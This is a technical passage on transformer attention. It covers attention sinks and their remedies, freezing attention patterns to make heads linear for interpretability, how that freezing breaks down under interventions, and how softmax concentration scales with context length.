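Sigmoid attention passes each score through an S-shaped curve separately, so the weights need not sum to one. Sinks almost vanish with sigmoid attention, but they return when the model divides the sigmoid weights by their sum. This is strong evidence that normalization drives sinks in transformers. The effect also held at 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07). *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) found that sigmoid attention can match softmax on language, images and speech if its outputs are kept small enough early in training.

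The model in the last row of the table keeps the softmax, but each head has an extra learned key whose value is fixed at zero. This key became the sink in 73% of heads. When Gu and colleagues gave it a large fixed value instead, much of the weight returned to the first token, as we would expect if a sink is useful because it adds nothing to the head's output.

Another solution is to let the head reduce its output after the softmax. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the query token's residual stream. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and also improved predictions. A gate that could only go down to 0.5 left the share at 45.1%, so the gate has to be able to get close to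 0. Gating the values instead of the output left the share at 29.7%, even though the largest activations fell from about 1,053 to 125, so sinks do not require enormous activations. For a frozen-pattern analysis, an output gate is one more nonlinear quantity to record and hold constant.

Some released models build the sink into the softmax. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned number $b$ for each head that competes with the token scores. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this number's share of the weight without scaling up the rest:

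$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to anything between 0 and 1, and adding the same constant to every score changes them. With $b = 0$, the head in the three-token example would write 0.528 instead of 0.575. If all three scores fell by 5, it would write only 0.040, whereas an ordinary softmax head would still write 0.575.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses the same design and reports large benefits when many layers use a sliding window, which limits attention to nearby tokens. The first token is usually outside that window, which may be why a built-in sink helps there. In other models, the built-in sink has not fully replaced the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports first-token sinks in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. It suggests that the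 model uses the first token to add a constant vector, which the built-in sink can't do because it has no value vector. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the same design in which the first token remained a sink in several heads. Predictions did not clearly improve, and MiniMax left the built-in sink out of its final recipe.

### Reading a pattern that contains a sink

A head can look fully concentrated on one token while it writes almost nothing. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value of 0.01, and another token has a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1. The sink contributes 0.0095 to the output and the other token contributes 0.05, more than five times as much, though a plot of the weights would make the other token look negligible. For this reason, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excludes sinks from its survey of what the 1,024 heads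 of Mistral-7B attend to, and reports their weight separately as each head's rate of abstention.

But a sink's value is not always small. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. Some had values less than a fifth of the normal size, so their heads wrote very little. Others had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. The attention patterns looked alike, but setting the sink's value to zero made little difference for the first kind and a clear difference for the second. Replacing a near-zero value with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. They did not measure language models, but the constant vector suggested for gpt-oss-20b would be a broadcast in this sense.

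A sink on one prompt is also weak evidence of what the head does on others. If we freeze the pattern of Gemma's apostrophe head on a text without apostrophes, its weight stays on the beginning-of-sequence token. The head then outputs almost nothing even if we insert the activations of an apostrophe, which would normally make it respond.

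## Holding the attention pattern fixed and what becomes linear

A head's output is linear in the residual stream once its attention weights are constants. Elhage and colleagues presented this as a thought experiment in which we run a model twice on the same text. On the first run we record every head's attention pattern, and on the second we use the recorded patterns instead of letting the heads compute them. If the model has no MLP layers and we ignore normalization, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call freezing attention patterns a standard way to divide the study of transformers into two steps. Researchers first work out what a model does given its attention patterns, then why it attends where it does.

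### One head as a linear map

Given the pattern $A$, a head gets from the residual stream to its output by three matrix multiplications, which act on different things. $W_V$ and $W_O$ change the vector at one position without looking at the others, while $A$ mixes positions and treats every entry of the vectors alike. If $x$ holds the stream vectors of all the tokens, Elhage and colleagues write the head as

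$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x.$$

$\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, and $\otimes$ is the tensor product. The product $A \otimes W_{OV}$ can be written as a block matrix in which the block from position $j$ to position $i$ is $A_{ij} W_{OV}$. Multiplying out the blocks for position $i$ gives back $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$.

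A frozen head is a very restricted linear map. With 1,000 tokens and a stream 512 entries wide, an arbitrary linear map from the stream to itself has about 262 billion entries. A frozen head has only the million entries of $A$, nearly half of them zero because of the causal mask, and the 262,144 entries of $W_{OV}$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the same for every prompt, so we only have to record $A$.

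### Sums of products

The residual stream adds each head's output to what was already there, so a frozen attention layer is the map $\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$. Putting the embedding $W_E$ before it and the unembedding $W_U$ after it gives a complete one-layer model:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

The first term is the direct path from a token to the prediction at the same position. It moves no information between positions, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. Each of the other terms comes from one attention head.

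With two layers we multiply two such maps, and products of heads appear:

$$(A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2})(A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}) = (A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}).$$

The product of two heads in different layers has the same form as a single head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads, and each additional twelve-head layer multiplies the total number of terms by 13.

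Virtual heads exist only in the expanded formula, so we cannot measure their importance by setting an activation to zero. Elhage and colleagues instead ran the model several times with all patterns frozen. In the first run they saved each head's output but added zero to the residual stream in its place, which leaves only the direct path. In each later run they added the outputs saved from the previous run, which brings in the single-head terms in the second run and the pairs in the third. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what each group of terms contributes. In their two-layer model the virtual heads contributed little, though they suspected that virtual heads might matter more in larger models. Because the patterns stayed at their true values, the test does not measure the effect of K-composition, which the induction heads in that model depended on.

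### Normalization, MLP layers and the code

A full model has other nonlinear parts. Holding the recorded divisors constant is enough to linearize normalization. Each divisor rescales every path through it, which makes the sizes of paths through different layers hard to compare. With biases, a frozen model is strictly a linear map plus a constant. Elhage and colleagues absorb the biases by giving the vectors an extra entry that always equals one.

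MLP layers are harder to linearize than attention. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the MLP's activation function prevented them from using the same approach. Later researchers have held different parts of the MLP fixed, and their choice determines what the linear map covers.

Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns, the normalization divisors and the whole MLP output constant, so the linear paths run only through the residual stream and the OV circuits. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and the linear paths between features give the edges of an attribution graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) replaces each MLP with a transcoder plus an error term that makes up the difference between their outputs on the given prompt, then freezes the feature activations. The direct effect of one feature on another is exact in this setup, but only conditional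 on the attention patterns and the divisors.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ReLU on each transcoder feature. The ReLU passes an active feature's input on unchanged, so the direct effects between active features are linear. Effects over several steps may not be linear, because a large enough change can switch a feature on or off. The paper proves that, for the recorded prompt, the contributions of all the starting points (embedding features, positions and error terms) add up exactly to the activation being explained.

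A fourth option is to freeze only part of the MLP's calculation, so that the linear map extends through the layer. This makes it possible to write an entire language model as a single linear map.

Freezing a pattern takes very little code. In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, the central lines might look like this:

```
pattern = softmax(scores).detach()
output = pattern @ values
```

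The `detach` call returns the same numbers but makes the gradient calculation treat them as constants. The model's output stays the same, and a backward pass from one logit yields that logit's row of the frozen map. Because `detach` affects only gradients, the first line still computes a new pattern for a changed prompt. To run the changed prompt with the old pattern, we have to save that pattern and insert it explicitly.

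### The frozen map and the full Jacobian

The frozen map and the full Jacobian are easy to confuse because both come from a gradient calculation on one prompt. Detaching the attention patterns in that calculation gives the frozen map. Otherwise, the result is the full Jacobian, which also includes the derivative of the patterns. The full Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of a very small change in the input, but multiplying it by the input does not generally give the output.

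In the three-token example, if we ignore normalization and multiply the residual stream by a factor $c$ at every position, the values scale by $c$ and the bilinear scores by $c^2$.

| | Result when multiplied by the original input | Change in output for $c = 1.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen map | 0.575 | +0.0058 |
| Full Jacobian | 1.424 | +0.0142 |
| The head's actual output | 0.575 | +0.0143 |

The frozen map reproduces the output at the given input but mispredicts how the output responds to small changes in that input. The full Jacobian predicts those changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output. Of the Jacobian's 1.424, 0.575 comes from the values and 0.849 from the derivative of the attention pattern. The product is even further from the output for a normalization step, where rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged and the full Jacobian times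 the input is therefore zero.

No single linear map gives the right output for every prompt. Doubling the input to a linear map doubles its output, but doubling the example head's input ($c = 2$) raises its output from 0.575 to 1.963, not 1.150. If a normalization step came first, the output would stay at 0.575, which isn't linear either. Without normalization, the exception is a head whose attention pattern never changes, such as an ideal previous-token head.

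A frozen map is exact but applies to only one prompt. One can instead fit a linear map for use on all prompts, though it will only be approximate. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaces attention layers with such fitted maps to speed up inference, and derives an upper bound on the error.

Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. This is a little generous to the frozen model, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope of the function at that point, while freezing the attention pattern removes the part of the slope that comes from the pattern. In the table, the frozen model misses more than half of the change even when the stream grows by only 1%.

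### Frozen maps of whole language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, built the frozen map for complete language models, from the input embeddings to the final vector that the unembedding turns into logits. The method works because each nonlinear step in these models has the form $M(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. For attention, $M(x)$ is $A \otimes W_{OV}$. For normalization it is division by the recorded spread. Many current models have an MLP activation called SwiGLU, which takes two linear readings of the stream, passes one of them through a smooth function called Swish, and multiplies the results entry by entry:

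$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(Wx) \odot (Zx), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(u) = u \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(u).$$

Golden detaches the Swish factor, which acts as a gate, and lets $Zx$ vary. The models also need linear layers without biases, which many open models have. The output is then a sum with one matrix for each input token,

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i.$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, each $J_i$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. It multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt because every frozen pattern and gate depends on it.

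On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error of this reconstruction was around $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers and $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers. Golden's revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. Because the error shrinks as numerical precision increases, it is rounding error, and the frozen map is exact for practical purposes. The full Jacobian's reconstruction was not close to the output. Each prompt needs its own calculation, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B.

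Exactness on one prompt is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many other matrices also achieve it. For any token $i$, we can set $J_i = y\, x_i^\top / \lVert x_i \rVert^2$ and all the other matrices to zero. The sum is still exactly $y$, but it attributes the whole output to a token we chose arbitrarily. The frozen map is more informative than this only because it comes from the model's own weights, attention patterns and gates.

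Even within that construction, we have to choose what to freeze. Suppose $Wx$ is a stream entry equal to 2 and $Zx$ is a different entry equal to 3. Swish(2) is 1.762, so the product $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)\,Zx$ is 5.285. If we freeze the Swish factor, the map is 1.762 times the second entry, which gets all the credit. If we instead freeze the second entry and the sigmoid, the map is 2.642 times the first entry, which gives the same output but assigns all the credit to the first entry. The choice is more natural in attention, because the values enter the output linearly and the scores go through the softmax.

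Golden also measured how many directions matter in each matrix. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it equals 1 if the matrix has only one such pair. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the other squared singular values add up to 1% of the largest. On the Marin prompt, the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and some of the input directions corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin".

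The paper concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The matrices support this in that one direction dominates, but that direction doesn't always carry the content. For the phrase "To see", it favoured "the", "a" and "what" in both models, and Golden found a similar preference for common, grammatically likely words in 21 of the 100 phrases. The first token also had the largest singular values on the Marin prompt. The paper attributes this to the positional encoding, but attention sinks may also contribute.

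The frozen map changes quickly as the input moves away from the prompt. In a network with ReLU activations and no biases, each gate is either 0 or 1 and stays constant under small changes to the input, so one matrix holds throughout a region and equals the full Jacobian there. Attention weights and Swish gates, however, change with almost any change in the input. Golden therefore calls language models "pointwise" linear, and notes that the matrices differ greatly even a short distance away. The paper suggests that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points in between. But that does little to help someone who wants to know what another word would have done, because swapping one word for another changes the input by a large amount.

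One experiment did apply a frozen map outside its own prompt. Golden took the map up to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B described the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as validation that the maps capture meaning. A simpler explanation is that a matrix with a stable rank near 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of the same vector, so the method may amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector. The three pilot examples are too few to show which explanation is right.

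### Value effect, pattern effect and interaction

Large changes can also be split exactly if we know the attention patterns before and after. Suppose we replace token A in the three-token example with one that has value 0 instead of 1 and score 0 instead of 2. The scores are now 0, 1 and 0, and the output falls from 0.575 to −0.212, a change of −0.787.

| Token | Weight | Value | Value effect | Pattern effect | Interaction |
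|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 → 0.212 | 1 → 0 | −0.665 | −0.453 | +0.453 |
| B | 0.245 → 0.576 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.090 → 0.212 | −1 → −1 | 0 | −0.122 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −0.665 | −0.575 | +0.453 |

The value effect uses the new values with the old weights, which is what a frozen-pattern analysis would predict. The pattern effect uses the new weights with the old values. The interaction is the remainder, equal to the change in each weight times the change in the same token's value. It is positive here because the other two columns count part of A's loss twice. A's contribution to the output falls by 0.665, from 0.665 to 0, but its value effect and pattern effect add up to −1.118. The interaction corrects for the extra 0.453.

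If $\Delta x_j$ is the change in the residual stream at position $j$ and $\Delta A_{ij}$ is the change in the weight, the general formula is

$$o_i' - o_i = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, \Delta x_j}_{\text{value effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j}_{\text{pattern effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij} W_{OV}\, \Delta x_j}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

This identity is exact. It holds for changes of any size, whether the weights changed because of the query, the keys or both. Token C's vector did not change, but C lowers the output by a further 0.122 because it gained some of the weight that A lost. In a frozen-pattern analysis, C's contribution to the change would be zero.

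The interaction is a product of two changes, so it shrinks faster than the value and pattern effects as the changes get smaller. If A's value fell by only 0.1 and its score by only 0.2, the value effect would be −0.067, the pattern effect −0.058 and the interaction +0.005. The full Jacobian describes infinitely small changes, so it has a value term and a pattern term but no interaction. For the full replacement, however, the interaction is more than half the size of the total change.

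The size of the value effect also depends on which prompt the frozen pattern comes from. With the original weights, it is −0.665. If we freeze the pattern from the changed prompt, the same fall in A's value accounts for only −0.212, because A has less weight there. We can remove the interaction by averaging the old and new weights for the value effect, and the old and new values for the pattern effect. The value effect is then −0.439 and the pattern effect is −0.349. Each split is exact, so a figure for the value effect means little unless we know which weights were used.

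In a model with several layers, the formula applies to one head at a time. The change $\Delta x_j$ that reaches a late head may already include the effects of changes in earlier heads' attention patterns. Freezing only the late head's pattern keeps those effects, while freezing every pattern in the model removes them.

### Adding up an output and predicting a change

On the original prompt, A contributes 0.665 to the output, B contributes nothing and C contributes −0.090. How much the output would lose without A depends on how we remove it. If we set A's value to zero and leave its score alone, the output falls by A's contribution of 0.665, to −0.090. Replacing A with the token from the table gives −0.212. Taking A out of the softmax altogether gives −0.269, because B and C then share all of the weight. The contributions are the same in all three cases because they use only the weights from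 the original run.

In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside square brackets and traced it to opening brackets earlier in the text, mostly through a single head that attends to brackets. At one token after a nested bracket had closed, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314.2% of the activation, and negative contributions, mainly from a closing-bracket feature, cancelled the excess. This breakdown correctly describes that one activation, but it doesn't imply that the activation would roughly triple if we deleted the closing bracket. Deleting it would also remove its score from the softmax and shift its weight to the other tokens, including the opening brackets.

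The same caution applies to a whole frozen model. Ameisen and colleagues note that their frozen model matches the original model's outputs exactly on the prompt but may use different mechanisms, so they check by perturbing both models and comparing the responses.

Hanna and Ameisen showed that the direct effects of a change can differ greatly from its full effect. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models less likely to choose "an", and amplifying those features on prompts where the models had failed made "an" much more likely. When they repeated both interventions with the other features held fixed, so that only direct effects remained, zeroing did much less damage and amplification hurt as often as it helped. They concluded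 that much of the influence of "accountant" passes through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". The experiment froze features and did not isolate attention patterns, but freezing an attention pattern blocks indirect effects in the same way.

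## Concentrated and diffuse attention, and when a fixed pattern predicts well

Freezing an attention pattern causes no error if the weights would have stayed the same. This may be more likely for concentrated patterns, where a single token has nearly all the weight, than for diffuse ones, which spread it over many tokens. The error also depends on the values of the attended tokens and on which scores change.

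### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest weight, which is 0.665 in the three-token example. Entropy takes the whole pattern into account:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j.$$

The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally, so the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens. The example has an entropy of 0.832, which corresponds to 2.3 effective tokens.

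Two attention patterns can have the same largest weight but very different effective numbers. A head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens has a largest weight of 0.5 and an effective number of 2. If it instead puts 0.5 on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others, the largest weight is still 0.5, but the effective number is 63.

Longer texts allow higher entropies, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy by $\log n$ to compare positions. It also averages the weights over all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which can make a layer look more diffuse than any of its heads. For example, if two heads each attend to a single but different token, each head has an entropy of zero, but the averaged pattern has an effective number of 2.

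### How concentrated trained heads are

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) measured the attention entropy of Llama models on web text and averaged it over heads and layers. The effective numbers below are the exponentials of those averages.

| Model size | Entropy, all tokens | Effective number | Entropy without the first token | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.40 | 4.1 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
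| 3 billion | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.54 | 12.7 |
| 8 billion | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |

Most of the apparent concentration comes from the attention sink. In the largest model, the first token received 0.708 of the attention weight on average, and the heads spread the rest over the equivalent of about 14 tokens.

Cunningham and Cirone also calculated how much each token contributes to the layer's output, accounting for the size and direction of its value. In the largest model, the entropy of these contributions was 1.79 with the first token and 2.27 without it. The output therefore draws on more tokens than the full pattern suggests, but fewer than the pattern without the sink suggests.

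Heads vary widely around these averages. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes some heads whose entropy stays below a tiny value such as $10^{-5}$ for every query, and others whose entropy rises and falls with the query. An entropy of $10^{-5}$ means that less than a millionth of the weight lies outside the top token. A head with constant entropy can still change its pattern by attending to a different token for each query.

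There is little evidence on how concentration varies by layer. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), attention entropy fell with depth in small decoder-only models, but only a few selected tasks were examined, too few for a general conclusion. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) mapped the entropy of every head in two Qwen3 models with the same number of layers and heads but different widths. The two maps looked very similar, but the map for Llama 3.2 1B looked different. A rule about which layers are concentrated may therefore not hold across model families.

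### The covariance criterion

Suppose an intervention changes the score of each token $j$ by a small amount $d_j$. From the softmax derivatives, the weight $a_j$ changes by $a_j(d_j - \bar d)$, where $\bar d = \sum_k a_k d_k$ is the average score change under the attention weights. Multiplying by the values and adding up gives the pattern effect:

$$\sum_j a_j (d_j - \bar d)\, v_j = \operatorname{Cov}_a(d, v).$$

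This is the covariance between the score changes and the values if we draw tokens with probabilities equal to their attention weights. It is the first-order error of a frozen pattern. It is zero if all the attended tokens have the same value, or if all their scores change by the same amount. It is large if the scores rise for tokens with one kind of value and fall for tokens with another.

A similar formula is exact for changes of any size. If $v'$ stands for the new values, then

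$$\text{true output} - \text{frozen output} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_a(e^d, v')}{\sum_j a_j e^{d_j}}.$$

When we replaced token A in the three-token example, its score fell by 2 and its value fell to 0. The formula gives −0.122, which equals the pattern effect of −0.575 plus the interaction of +0.453.

The next table applies the criterion to five cases. In each, some scores rise by 0.2 and the values stay as they are.

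| Weights | Values | Scores that rise | Effective number | Change that freezing misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, equal | All 1 | Any | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens, equal | Half 1, half −1 | One token with value 1 | 1,000 | +0.0002 |
| 1,000 tokens, equal | Half 1, half −1 | Every token with value 1 | 1,000 | +0.100 |
| Two tokens, 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 | The first | 2 | +0.100 |
| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 and −1 | The second | 1.06 | −0.004 |

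The three heads with an effective number of 1,000 have errors ranging from zero to 0.100, so we can't judge from entropy alone whether freezing is safe. The second and third cases differ in how many scores change. An intervention on one source token alters only one score, which has little effect on a diffuse head. A changed query can alter all the scores, and if it raises the score of every token with the same kind of value, the diffuse head responds just as strongly as one that is split between two tokens.

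*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a stability bound that fits this. The total change in the attention weights is at most roughly the total change in the scores, divided by the number of tokens and multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the spread of the scores. With 1,000 tokens, the bound is small if one score changes, but not if 500 do.

Score changes that are unrelated to the values mostly cancel out in a diffuse head. With $n$ equally weighted tokens, their covariance with the values is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the product of the two standard deviations, or about 3% for 1,000 tokens.

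With only two tokens, the covariance is

$$a(1-a)(v_1 - v_2)(d_1 - d_2),$$

where $a$ is the weight of the first token. It peaks at $a = 1/2$, when it equals a quarter of the difference in values times the difference in score changes. No pattern can do worse than this. A standard deviation is at most half the range, and a covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations, so the error never exceeds a quarter of the product of the two ranges. A head split evenly between two tokens with different values reaches that limit when only one of the scores changes.

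In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Cirone found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between the values of tokens other than the first. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 1.26 times their length. So similar values will seldom explain why a frozen pattern works in this model, though individual heads may be exceptions.

The relative size of the error also depends on whether we compare it with the values or with the head's output. If a sink with a value of zero has 0.95 of the weight, the head's output is small compared with the values, and so is any error from a modest score change. But raising all the other scores by 0.5 would increase the output by 60%, and a frozen pattern would capture none of that increase.

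### Heads that switch

A nearly one-hot head looks safe in the last case in the table, where the score change is small, but a larger change can move most of its weight to another token. If two tokens' scores differ by 5, the top one has a weight of 0.993. Its weight is still 0.953 if the gap shrinks to 3, but it falls to 0.731 at a gap of 1 and to 0.007 once the other token is ahead by 5. For the full change from 5 ahead to 5 behind, the covariance at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.07. To judge whether a concentrated pattern will hold, we have to compare the gap with the largest score change the intervention might cause.

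Luger and colleagues found a clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The weight dropped to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital.

The word "a" mattered because an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head tends to attend between places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences that each listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city.

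When "Ivory Coast" was changed to "Zambia", the log-odds of the weight on "a" fell from 1.9 to −2.4, so its score dropped by 4.3 relative to the competing scores. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at 0.87 would have given a weight of about 0.38. A pattern frozen on the original prompt would have kept the weight at 0.87.

Luger and colleagues also tried the 51 other African countries and found a median weight of 0.27. They emphasise that this is well above the figure for Zambia, which supports their account of the head. But a typical swap of one country for another also removes most of the weight, which matters to anyone who wants to freeze the pattern.

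A second head in the same model attends from the second token of a year back to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They had seen no sign of this limit in the attention patterns of individual examples or in the features behind the attention scores. If we froze the pattern on a prompt with 1776 and changed the year to 1990, the head would still copy from "1" at full strength.

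### Longer texts need larger gaps

A concentrated head has to keep its top score ahead of all the others combined. If the gap to the next-highest score is $D$, every other token has at most $e^{-D}$ times the top token's weight. With $n$ tokens, this gives

$$1 - a_{\text{top}} \le (n-1)\,e^{-D}.$$

*SSA* (2025) gives a slightly sharper bound, $a_{\text{top}} \ge 1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-D})$, which is exact when all the other tokens tie for second place. In that worst case, a weight of 0.9 requires a gap $D$ of 4.4 with 10 tokens, 9.1 with 1,000 and 16.0 with a million. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required gap. Real heads can often reach the same weight with a smaller gap because most tokens score far below second place.

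In a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, attention scores stay within fixed limits however long the text is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no weight over $n$ tokens can exceed $e^\delta / n$. Every weight in a head that attends to the whole text must therefore approach zero as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* and call it dispersion.

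How soon it happens depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured $\delta$, the spread of scores, in every head. It averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B, with a range of 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.74. At a spread of 5.69, no token out of 4,000 can have more than about 7% of the weight. This is hard to reconcile with the average sink weight of 0.708 in Llama, though the models and texts were different. A head with a spread of 14.78 could give one token 0.9 of the weight in a text of up to about 290,000 tokens, and at 32.74 the limit doesn't matter for a text of any practical length. The theorem therefore seriously constrains typical heads but has very little effect on the sharpest ones.

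They also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, while the head's attention spread more evenly across the items.

Flattening may not be the whole explanation. Veličković and colleagues also tried an adaptive temperature, which divides the scores by a number that depends on the pattern's entropy, so that a flat pattern becomes sharper. This raised accuracy only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. Sharpening helps little when the wrong item has the highest score, which they expect to happen more often in large sets. They fitted their temperature rule to this task, and it didn't work on a set of thirty algorithmic tasks when they inserted it into Gemma 2B without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the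 model with it, results improved on nearly all of the tasks.

Prompt length also affects how far a frozen pattern can be trusted. Increasing the number of competing tokens with similar scores tenfold lowers the log-odds of the top token by 2.3. A head that keeps attending to the top token despite a large score change on a short prompt may therefore shift its attention after a much smaller change on a long prompt.

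### Scaling the scores with length

The best-known remedy multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) introduced a softmax of this kind. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, gives the factor as $s \log n$, where each head learns its own $s$. The gap $D$ then becomes $s D \log n$, and the bound on the weight outside the top token becomes

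$$(n-1)\,e^{-sD\log n} = (n-1)\,n^{-sD}.$$

This shrinks as the text grows if $sD$ is greater than 1. The same factor also multiplies every score change, so it makes the weights in a diffuse pattern more sensitive to an intervention.

Other methods use different powers of $\log n$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why no single power is right for all models. They count the tokens $N(t)$ whose scores are within $t$ of the top score, including the top token itself, and define

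$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

The leading tokens get nearly equal weights if the scaling factor is far below $\Lambda$, and the top token gets almost all the weight if it is far above. When all the other tokens are at the same gap $D$, $\Lambda$ is $\log n / D$, so an unscaled head is concentrated only if the gap is well above $\log n$, as in the simple bound. But a few tokens with scores close to the top can matter more than thousands with much lower scores. Ten tokens within 1 of the top score give a ratio of 2.3, while 10,000 tokens within 12 give only 0.77.

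Hayase and Karakida tested this on Qwen-7B-Chat, which had a training length of 8,192 tokens and by default scales its attention scores in proportion to $\log n$ on longer texts. At 32,768 tokens, predictions were best when the scores were multiplied by the square of the default factor, 1.33 rather than 1.15. The attention scores alone suggested a power of about 1.75. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters, they learned a factor for each position during training, which grew roughly as $(\log n)^{0.4}$, while the scores suggested a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The agreement is only approximate, and $\log n$ varies too little over these lengths to determine the power precisely. Still, the power differed from 1 in both models, in the direction the scores suggested.

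*SharpDraft* (2026) addresses the same problem in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It separates the effect of having more keys from changes in how far the top keys stand out, then scales the queries to preserve the total weight on those top keys.

A more radical option is to replace the softmax, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) does with α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If $k$ tokens have high scores and the rest have low ones, each of the $k$ can keep a weight of about $1/k$ however long the context is.

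### Hard attention in theory

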